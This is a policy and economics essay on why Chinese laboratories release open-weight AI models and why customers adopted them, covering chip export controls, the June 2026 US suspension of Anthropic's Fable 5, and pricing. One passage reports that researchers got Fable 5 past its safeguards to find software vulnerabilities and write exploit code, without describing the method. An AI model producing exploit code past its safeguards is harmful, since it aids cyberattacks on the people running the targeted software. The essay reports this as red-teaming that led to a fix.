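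Liang's account of the compressed attention memory is mixed too. A young researcher reviewed how attention designs had developed and thought of an alternative, and a team spent months making it work, which sounds like ordinary research. But Liang also said that DeepSeek studied new structures to get stronger models "with limited resources", and estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result.

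The incentive, however strong, applies equally to a closed model. A laboratory that can answer requests at a tenth of its rivals' cost could withhold its weights, charge half the rivals' price and keep the difference. OpenAI's Luna is already cheap and closed. The argument that the controls led developers to publish their models therefore needs another reason, and the best candidate is the shortage of chips for inference.

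### A laboratory short of chips can let others pay for inference

Suppose a laboratory owns 10,000 chips, and its new model attracts enough users to occupy 15,000. If the model is closed, the laboratory has to turn some customers away, and it cannot train its next model on the chips that serve the rest. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies can serve customers on their own chips. The laboratory loses the revenue from those customers but can keep most of its 10,000 chips for training. An American host may run the model on chips that the laboratory could not legally buy.

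Webster (2026) similarly argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users while also training their next model. Meinhardt and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have no large cloud businesses of their own and seem to rely on partners to deploy their models.

When DeepSeek launched V4, it warned that "the throughput of V4-Pro is currently very limited" because the company lacked high-end computing power, according to a translation in China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*. Throughput is the number of tokens a model can process in a given time. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* reports that the Pro model cost up to 12 times as much as Flash for the same reason. DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of its Ascend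 950 supernodes in the second half of 2026. Each supernode links many Chinese-made AI chips into one system.

DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent in May, before the second half of the year began. Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters, reports that the company did not confirm whether better Huawei supply had made the cut possible. The chips may have arrived early, or the original price may have reflected factors besides the chip shortage.

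Companies with Nvidia chips could run V4-Pro without waiting for Huawei. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving models, ran it well from early on. Companies other than the developer often host Chinese models, according to OpenRouter's figures.

All this shows that publishing can relieve a shortage of inference chips, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek publishes because of the shortage. The 2026 notice explains a price and a limit on service, not the decision to publish, and DeepSeek was already publishing models before it had more customers than it could serve.

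The early licences also fit this explanation poorly. Meinhardt and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3's licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. A company that wanted outside hosts to take over its customers would be unlikely to start with those terms. DeepSeek released R1 a month later under the permissive MIT licence. Its need for outside hosts may have grown by then, but other motives could explain the change just as well.

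A laboratory can also let other companies run its model without publishing the weights. Anthropic, for example, lets Amazon sell access to Claude from Amazon's data centres while the weights stay private. A Chinese laboratory might find such deals harder to make, since foreign hosts and their customers may distrust a private model from a Chinese company. Publishing also lets any host run the model without negotiating a contract. A shortage of inference chips therefore gives a laboratory a reason to let others run its model, but not a reason to publish the weights unless private licensing would work badly.

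Alibaba offers a rough test of this view because it is China's leading cloud provider and has far more computing capacity than the start-ups. If a shortage of inference chips drives publication, Alibaba should have less reason to publish. In early 2026 it kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is its business interests, since it could serve the users itself and sell them other cloud services. But Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, and nothing suggests that it had run out of chips in between.

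It also followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue. A laboratory can then publish its weights, leave much of the inference to companies with more chips, and still earn money from it. This explains openness better than the other ways a chip shortage could matter. It also helps explain low prices, because hosts of the same model have to compete.

### Outside engineers and attention

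Publishing can also bring a laboratory help that it could not easily hire. Engineers elsewhere run the model, find faults and make it faster at their own employers' expense, and the laboratory can use any improvements they publish. The attention attracts recruits and investors, and the recruits may find further ways to save computing. A laboratory has more to gain from such improvements and savings when it cannot buy more chips.

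Liang explained DeepSeek's decision to publish by telling his interviewer that technical staff feel "a great sense of accomplishment" when others follow their work, and that contributing earns the company respect. He argued that keeping models closed protects a company only temporarily, so DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. Researchers at other Chinese laboratories also see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Webster thinks other start-ups learned from DeepSeek's sudden fame that publishing could help them attract investment and staff.

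When DeepSeek publishes ways to save computing, the benefits also reach companies with many more chips. Its published training method GRPO reduces the computing needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. Hugging Face quotes Jerry Tworek, then a research leader at OpenAI, saying that GRPO had sped up reinforcement learning research at most American laboratories.

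Hugging Face argues more broadly that publishing models lets a country short of chips get more models from the same supply. One laboratory pays for the expensive first stage of training, and others can then specialise the published model at much lower cost. The essay's example is R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 for less than $300,000, about a twentieth of V3's stated cost. But DeepSeek already owned V3 and could have reused it without publishing it. A better example is the many Chinese laboratories that saved computing by building their early models on Llama, which the American company Meta had published.

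Meta published Llama without facing any chip controls, and Mistral published models too. Publishing attracts engineers and attention wherever a laboratory is based, which explains well why laboratories publish but gives little reason to think the controls were necessary. At most, a shortage of chips makes outside help more valuable. Publishing lowers prices only indirectly, when volunteers or hosting companies find faster ways to run a model.

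### Open models and Chinese chips are tuned to each other

Programmers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so a rival chip can run it more slowly than the chip's specifications suggest. To attract customers, a Chinese chipmaker has to make popular models run well on its hardware. Open weights and published code let its engineers start that work immediately. As the chips improve, hosts can serve the models more cheaply, and model developers have more reason to design for those chips. The controls started this process by making the supply of Nvidia chips unreliable.

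Liang said in 2024 that many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked a supporting technical community and had only second-hand information. In 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, dismissed worries about the export controls and argued that an increasingly open-source environment would help China (Fortune, 2025).

The tuning has become much closer since then. In early 2025, the hosting company SiliconFlow was running R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips a couple of weeks after the model's release, according to Hugging Face. Later that year, DeepSeek's documentation for V3.1 described a number format meant for "next-gen domestic chips". In April 2026, Huawei announced support for V4 on its newest chips within hours of the model's release, Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. DeepSeek also used both Nvidia and Huawei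 chips to test V4's method of moving data between experts, which sped up ordinary inference by 50 to 73% compared with strong versions that lacked it.

Huawei's speed suggests that it had worked with V4 before its public release. If so, Huawei could have helped DeepSeek with a closed model too. Publication matters more for smaller chipmakers and cloud companies without such a partnership. It also helps Nvidia's customers, because the version of the data-moving code that DeepSeek published was for Nvidia chips.

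It is unclear how far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4, while Gizchina reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed the training hardware. Running a model on a chip is easier than training one on it, so Huawei's support for V4 does not show that the model was trained on Ascend chips.

The short supply and lower quality of Huawei's chips limit the effect on price. Controls on chipmaking equipment have kept Huawei from increasing production as fast as it would like. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, people who work with Huawei's chips described them as about two generations behind the leading international ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Tuning gives laboratories some reason to publish and may make their models cheaper as production grows. But it cannot explain why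 DeepSeek was publishing cheap models in 2024, when hardly anyone ran them on Chinese chips.

### What the laboratories say about publishing

Liang's 2024 interview is the most direct statement by the head of a Chinese laboratory on why it publishes its models. When asked how DeepSeek would protect itself if it gave its work away, he said open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

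Liang brought up chips in reply to a different question, about raising funds. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its real difficulty was the ban on shipping advanced chips. Founders may cite a principle to hide a weakness, but Liang was plainly willing to complain about the controls, and he could easily have said so if they were his main reason for publishing. The interview took place before DeepSeek had users worldwide to serve, so the shortage of inference chips may have become a reason later.

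TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising about $10 billion by May 2026, and that Liang told investors open-source research towards artificial general intelligence would come before commercialisation. A transcript of an investor meeting that month leaked in July. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), Liang said only a lack of computing power was keeping China's top laboratories from catching up with American ones. Sinocism published a translation of a version that a Chinese company had compiled and lightly edited from more than three hours of conversation, so the wording may not be exactly his.

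The other laboratories' motives are harder to establish from their leaders' words. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, told a 2026 meeting of Chinese AI researchers that the company had "open-sourced a lot", in the translation from ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, but he did not say why in that remark. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the best evidence is the terms they set for outside companies that host their models. Those terms do not show that a chip shortage made either company publish, because a laboratory with plenty of chips could also want a share of its hosts' revenue.

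## The view that losing access to American models pushed users to open weights

The shift to open-weight models also required customers who wanted them, whatever led Chinese laboratories to publish their weights. One explanation for this demand is that customers had lost access to American closed models, or feared they would, and wanted models that nobody could take away.

### What a permanent copy is worth

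A hypothetical insurer in Toronto uses an American closed model to process claims. An open-weight model would make slightly more mistakes, and switching to it would cost the insurer $60,000 a year, net of any difference in price. But if the insurer lost the closed model with no replacement ready, claims would pile up for weeks, at a cost of $1.2 million.

The average yearly cost of relying on the closed model is the chance of a cut-off that year times $1.2 million. It equals the $60,000 cost of switching when the chance is

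60,000 ÷ 1,200,000 = 5%

If the chance of a cut-off is above 5%, the weaker model is the better choice on average, even though the insurer would have to deal with its mistakes every day and might never be cut off.

The insurer could also keep the closed model and spend $20,000 a year preparing the open one as a fallback. It would store the weights, test the open model on real claims and arrange for a company to host it. Switching after a cut-off would then cost $100,000.

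| Choice | Cost every year | Extra cost after a cut-off | Average yearly cost at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model only | $0 | $1,200,000 | $120,000 |
| Open-weight model only | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Closed model with an open-weight fallback | $20,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |

With these numbers, the fallback is cheapest if the yearly risk of losing access is between about 2% and 40%. Costs vary by buyer, and a hospital might pay well over the average loss to avoid an outage. Still, when the risk is modest, it usually makes more sense to prepare an open-weight model than to move all the work to it.

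An insurer that keeps an open-weight model as a fallback still sends nearly all its tokens to the American model, so the fallback hardly shows up in usage counts. Fear of losing access could therefore have changed many companies' plans without causing much of the rise in open-weight tokens.

### American companies' own rules for China

Before June 2026, the users most likely to lose access to American models were in China. OpenAI did not offer its service there, but many Chinese developers had found ways to use it. In June 2024, OpenAI told them it would start blocking their requests on 9 July. But Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, said its business customers in China would keep their access.

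In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, including China. The rule applied wherever the customer operated, so a Chinese firm could no longer use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. No published export rule required OpenAI or Anthropic to take these steps.

Chinese suppliers quickly tried to win over the customers who had lost access. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered OpenAI's users free tokens or help with moving in 2024, and Zhipu made a similar offer to Claude's users in 2025. These offers do not show how many people moved. They were also for the suppliers' own hosted services, and Baidu's main models were still closed in 2024, so a developer who lost access to OpenAI's models that summer could easily have switched to a closed Chinese model.

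China's own rules had already kept American models out of much of the market. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register. Regulators have registered hundreds of Chinese services but, as far as is publicly known, no American closed model. A company building a public chatbot in China would probably have needed a different model even if OpenAI had been willing to serve it.

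Those rules exempt organisations that do not offer the service to the public. The American companies' restrictions therefore probably mattered most for work such as programming and research. Scientists at Chinese institutions do use Chinese open-weight models far more than others, though they could have downloaded Llama instead.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

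Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to provide either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter.

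Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

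The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously to the concern, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other available models could find the same flaws.

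Customers could hardly have foreseen the order from the published rules. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it novel to treat remote access to a model as an export. BIS had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction worldwide. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

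On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at roughly 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

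He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had disabled it. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic kept talking to the government about access for its other partners.

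Most customers probably lost little in practice. Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short a time to build much on it, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The cut-off may have had a greater effect on expectations, since anyone who had thought a government cut-off very unlikely now had an example of one that took effect within hours.

### Customer approval for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next models soon faced restrictions too, which limited the option of moving from Anthropic to another American laboratory. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the company limited the preview at the government's request and shared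 the participants' names with officials. It adds that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July, after more government testing. A White House official denied having given permission and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The limit on access was legally very different from Lutnick's order to Anthropic, and it delayed new models rather than taking away ones that customers were already using. But American companies outside the approved group also had to wait, and the limit covered Luna, the cheapest of the three models, as well as the more powerful Sol.

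The two episodes make a better case for open weights than the Anthropic order alone, because contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI protect a company if one supplier fails, but not if the US government restricts both. Yet by September Luna was the most-used model on OpenRouter, so the episode evidently did not deter many developers from using a cheap closed American model.

### What governments said and did

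Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded on 14 June by saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He said countries would be at fault if they accepted the situation and failed to diversify. He was stating an intention, which he linked to Canada's wider effort to rely less on trade with the United States.

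At the G7 summit three days later, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the US action "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He promised more money for French AI as a fallback, but his immediate aim was to regain access to the American models. He pressed Washington to keep sharing its best models, and Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he explored ways for "trusted partners" to use them.

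Other European politicians called for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computing infrastructure and data under a country's own control. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes proposals to support the French company Mistral and to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. Sovereign AI doesn't require open weights, since a European government could pay for a closed model on European servers.

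Some of the policies that people associate with the suspension came before it. On 3 June, the European Commission published its plan to expand European computing, which includes tripling data centre capacity over five to seven years. Developers in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore built models on Alibaba's Qwen for their national AI efforts in 2025, so the June order cannot have caused their move to open weights.

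### Zhipu's release

Zhipu announced its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June, the day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called the sudden restriction "deeply regrettable" and wrote that "Science should be global." Thorbecke notes in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Zhipu timed the launch for 5:21 pm, apparently a reference to the minute Anthropic received the order.

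At 5:21, however, only paying subscribers to Zhipu's coding service got the model. GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026) reports that the company promised to release the weights the following week. Zhipu then released them under the MIT licence with no regional restrictions, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*.

Zhipu did release GLM-5.2, but the suspension can't have led it to develop the model, because training such a model takes much longer than a day. The suspension may have affected the launch date or the terms, and it certainly gave Zhipu a sales pitch. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) counts four open-weight coding models that buyers could fall back on that week and notes that two of the releases were already under way when the order arrived.

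Zhipu's shares closed 32.8% higher on the first trading day after the announcement, according to the South China Morning Post. In *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, Shen (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute as saying the market had "immediately understood the opening". The rise shows that investors expected Zhipu to gain customers, but it does not show that the company had gained any.

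GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than the model customers had lost. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives scores from a test in which AI agents produce business documents: 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. These are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the gap between two scores predicts how often each side wins. Against Fable 5, GLM-5.2's expected share of wins is

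1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1,587 − 1,266) ÷ 400)) ≈ 14%

GLM-5.2's win rate against Opus 4.8 is about 37%. So for documents like these, a customer who lost access to Fable 5 would usually have done better with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's older model, than with GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 was also far cheaper, averaging $2.40 per task on the same test compared with $31 for Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that switched to it in June would have gained a model nobody could withdraw and saved more than 90%, so the switch alone would not show which benefit persuaded it.

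### What company buyers did

Buyers who commented mostly expressed interest in alternatives. Dawn quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, who said he had come to depend on Fable 5 and called its withdrawal "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, said that depending on one leading model made a product "a whole lot less reliable" and that large companies no longer bought from only one AI supplier. Neither described replacing an American model with an open-weight one because of the order.

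Gartner's *First Take* likewise advised technology executives to pay for "minimum backup options" and make sure they could switch quickly in a crisis. Such a backup is like the fallback in the insurer example, and a company could have one while still doing all its everyday work on Claude.

Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, tried to keep the American model by suing to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Lindy did switch from Claude to DeepSeek, but its chief executive talked about the savings.

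### Whether open weights only change the dependence

Critics of this view argue that buyers of open-weight models exchange one dependence for another. The National Law Review article on choosing between American and Chinese models says that Chinese models avoid an American off switch but come "wired to a different panel, in a different capital". It also warns that American companies subject to export controls can violate them through the way they work with a Chinese model.

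Users of open-weight models depend most immediately on whoever hosts them. GLM-5.2 is too large for a desktop computer, and Tom's Hardware describes Zhipu's own paid service as the most practical way to use it. A company that uses that service can lose access just as Anthropic's customers did, and its data may go to a Chinese supplier. But it can switch to another host, or keep a copy of the weights and rent chips to run the model if needed.

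Chips are a harder problem. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and the European Union gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside suppliers. Europeans who download a Chinese model may therefore still run it on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, and the US government could restrict access to either. Owning the chips reduces this risk, because a new export rule can stop a company from buying more but doesn't normally disable the ones it already has.

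The supply of new models is not secure either. Alibaba has already kept one of its best models closed, and Beijing could restrict what laboratories publish. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are dangerous, China "will also not want them to be open".

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) accept much of this criticism. They find that open weights are a more capable hedge than people assume, but also more exposed to politics. For countries that cannot train leading models themselves, they recommend combining open weights with negotiated access to American models, shared computing and control over where models run.

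Existing copies of open-weight models would keep working even if no new models were released. A copy of GLM-5.2 could process the Toronto insurer's claims as well in 2028 as it did in 2026. A bank defending itself against attackers who use newer models would have more reason to worry about falling behind.

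## The view that price, performance and business strategy explain the shift

Companies that explain why they moved work to open-weight models mainly cite cost. The third explanation is that cost was in fact their main reason, and that laboratories published weights because it suited their business, with or without American restrictions.

### One agent's monthly bill

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix 1,000 software bugs a month. For each bug, the agent calls a model 40 times, and each call sends about 50,000 tokens of code and instructions and returns 1,000. Over the month, the agent sends 2 billion tokens and receives 40 million. About 90% of the tokens it sends are repeated from earlier calls, and suppliers bill those at the lower cache-read rate.

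Anthropic launched Opus 5 in summer 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and DeepSeek steeply raised its V4-Pro prices on 17 August (Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*). Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model (Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Alibaba charges $1.50 and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max, a closed model (TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*).

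DeepSeek publishes its own rate for repeated text. The bills below assume that the other three charge a tenth of their input price for it, as Anthropic usually does. With tokens in millions, the sum for Opus 5 is

(200 × $5) + (1,800 × $0.50) + (40 × $25) = $2,900

| Model | Weights | New input, per million | Repeated input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Closed | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $2,900 |
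| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1,160 |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | $1.50 | $0.15 | $4.50 | $750 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, busy hours | Open | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $502 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, before 17 August | Open | $0.44 | $0.004 | $0.87 | $130 |

Even after the rise, V4-Pro costs 83% less than Opus 5 for this work. The Decoder reports that Justin Summerville, an OpenRouter employee, put the savings from Chinese open models at 60 to 90%. Qwen4-Max is cheaper than Kimi K3.1 Pro, although nobody outside Alibaba can download it.

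The actual bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses to finish a task. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, accounted for this by running the same tasks on each model. Before the August price rise, it found V4-Pro 12 to 19 times cheaper than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Цены на DeepSeek резко выросли. Рост достиг 1100%* (2026).

A company that pays a flat monthly fee per employee sees none of these differences. An engineer who runs an agent all day costs it no more than one who types two questions. But a typed question might use a thousand tokens, while each repair in this example uses about 2 million, so agents made it hard for suppliers to keep charging flat fees. As suppliers moved more business customers to usage-based billing in 2026, those customers' invoices began to reflect the cost of choosing an expensive model.

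Whether the price difference leads anyone to switch depends on how many repairs they need. At 1,000 repairs a month, moving from Opus 5 to V4-Pro saves about $2,400, which would hardly pay for testing the new model. The saving rises to about $240,000 a month at 100,000 repairs.

### Which work moves

The saving comes to about $2.40 per repair. If a failed repair costs $40 of an engineer's time, the cheaper model stops being worthwhile once its failure rate exceeds that of Opus 5 by

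2.40 ÷ 40 = 6 percentage points

The two models may fail about equally often on routine faults, so the company should use the one with the lower price for those. On hard faults, Opus 5's failure rate could easily be 20 points lower, which would make it cheaper overall. A company that thinks this way will split its work between models.

Several companies use American models for their most demanding work and cheaper Chinese models for the rest. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, sends its most complex tasks to Anthropic's Fable and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to a post by its co-founder Andy Fang cited in Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. DoorDash said the combination performed better and cost less than using two Anthropic models. At Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, staff use OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models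 for high-stakes work and cheaper Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Zhipu's, for other tasks. Lindy, which moved entirely from Claude to DeepSeek, looks like the exception, though its chief executive also attributed the move to savings.

Indian start-ups give similar reasons. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites a venture investor who told Nikkei Asia that start-ups were cutting costs by "an order of magnitude" with Chinese models.

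These are public statements, and a company might not want to say openly that it distrusts Washington. But DoorDash and Harvey both left their most important work with American suppliers, which is evidence that they weren't mainly worried about losing American models. A firm with that worry would want a replacement for its most important work first.

American laboratories responded as if they were losing customers over price. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and its mid-range Terra by 20%, and Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, according to Global Times. It cites a Financial Times report that the companies were trying to keep customers from leaving for Chinese rivals. Luna's output price fell to $1.20 per million tokens. That is slightly below the $1.32 DeepSeek now charges for V4-Flash in busy hours, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to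 cost four times more*.

Performance helps explain why customers who wanted open-weight models chose Chinese ones. Meta, Google and Nvidia also publish open-weight models, but Kotasthane and colleagues say that these score lower than the Chinese ones on tests of coding and agent work. That difference would explain why researchers moved from Llama to Qwen even though anyone could download both.

### Why a challenger gives away what a leader sells

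In March 2024, before Moonshot published its main models, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said it would very likely be irrational for a company with a leading model to give it away. He expected "the laggards" to give theirs away.

A hypothetical example illustrates his reasoning. Suppose a leading laboratory earns $100 million a month from its best model, a challenger earns $1 million from its own, and publishing would cost either of them 80% of those sales. The leader would lose $80 million a month and the challenger $800,000. If the publicity brought either one $5 million a month in other business, only the challenger would gain by publishing.

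By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described the decision as part belief and part strategy. He thought openness helped to find customers, such as a start-up that trains K2 further to build an agent for legal work, but he did not think it improved the underlying model. Kotasthane and colleagues quote both interviews, and the change between them is what one would expect if Moonshot had concluded it was not the leader.

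For Alibaba, the other business is cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said that open models raise demand for AI, and so for the computing power Alibaba sells to train and run it. He argued that companies that sell only models would struggle to make money from open ones. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that growth to developers building on Qwen. But customers were also buying more computing for other AI work, so the revenue figure isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

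Publishing model weights also hurts rivals that make their money by selling access. A customer will not pay much for a closed model when a free one is nearly as good, so each strong release lowers the price that OpenAI or Anthropic can charge. Alibaba loses less than they do because it also rents out computers, and when models get cheaper, people run more of them, often on rented computers.

Meta had a similar motive, though it faced no chip controls. It makes its money from advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that the company did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology. The French start-up Mistral needed to get noticed, and it released the weights of its first models in 2023. In February 2024 it kept its more powerful Mistral Large closed and sold access through its own service and Microsoft's cloud.

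Competition within China, which the Chinese press called the "Hundred Model War", made it hard for any one company to keep its models closed. Developers had registered 820 language models with the internet regulator by early 2026. Local governments increased the number of developers by paying 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. Tsai said that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Alibaba's AI staff cancelled their holidays and slept at the office until they had a competitive model to release.

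Baidu is the clearest case for this view. Its founder, Robin Li, defended closed models in 2024. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would publish its next main model, and it has since released the weights of several, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe. Losing users to a free rival explains this change more readily than American chip controls, which applied to Baidu both before and after it.

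### Beijing's support for open source

Chinese leaders had encouraged open source for years before the chip controls of October 2022.

| Date | Policy | What it encouraged | Before October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | "Internet Plus" guidelines | Publishing companies' own software and the results of state-funded research; open-source communities | Yes |
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | "Open source and openness" as a principle of AI development | Yes |
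| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | Publishing source code and hardware designs; open-source communities | Yes |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | Open-source AI projects; university credit for students who contribute to them | No |

The first two documents are weaker evidence than their dates suggest. Webster notes that the 2017 plan used "open source and openness" to mean sharing software and research in general, and that its drafters could not have foreseen today's language models. Publishing the weights of a model that was very expensive to train is a much bigger step than that kind of sharing.

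The 2021 plan came before the chip controls of October 2022 but after other American restrictions. In 2019 Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and the company lost Google's apps and services on its new Android phones. That gave China's government a strong reason to favour software that no foreign supplier could withdraw. The plan is good evidence that the chip controls did not create the policy, but earlier American restrictions may still have influenced it.

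General encouragement also leaves each company free to decide whether to open its models. Baidu kept its main models closed for years under these policies. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open models but was not the only reason for it. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough.

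A March 2026 staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, goes further. Kotasthane and colleagues quote its conclusion that China's open-source strategy is "a coherent doctrine" and "not a second-best adaptation" to the chip controls. That may well describe the policy now, but the Chinese government could have built the doctrine from what companies first did out of necessity.

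### Whether laboratories stay open when it stops paying

If laboratories release open weights for business reasons, they should raise prices once they have enough customers and withhold weights when that would earn them more. By late 2026 both had begun to happen, though not everywhere.

In May, DeepSeek said V4-Pro's low price was permanent. In August, it raised the output price from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens in busy hours, and to half that at other times. The price of repeated input, which agents use most, rose twelvefold in busy hours. The agent in the example would cost $502 a month instead of $130, or $251 if it ran only outside busy hours.

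DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public when it increased its prices, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times*. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the company might no longer need very low prices to attract users. But DeepSeek left V4-Pro's weights public, so other hosts can still run the model and charge less, which limits how far DeepSeek can raise its own price.

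Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without releasing the weights, and promised to publish smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and the top Qwen 3.6 model closed before it published the largest Qwen 3.8 model. Mistral likewise gave away small models and sold its best one in 2024.

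Less than two weeks earlier, Moonshot had instead published the weights of its own flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). The model's licence requires a separate agreement from any company that offers the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, so Moonshot can still earn money from the largest hosts.

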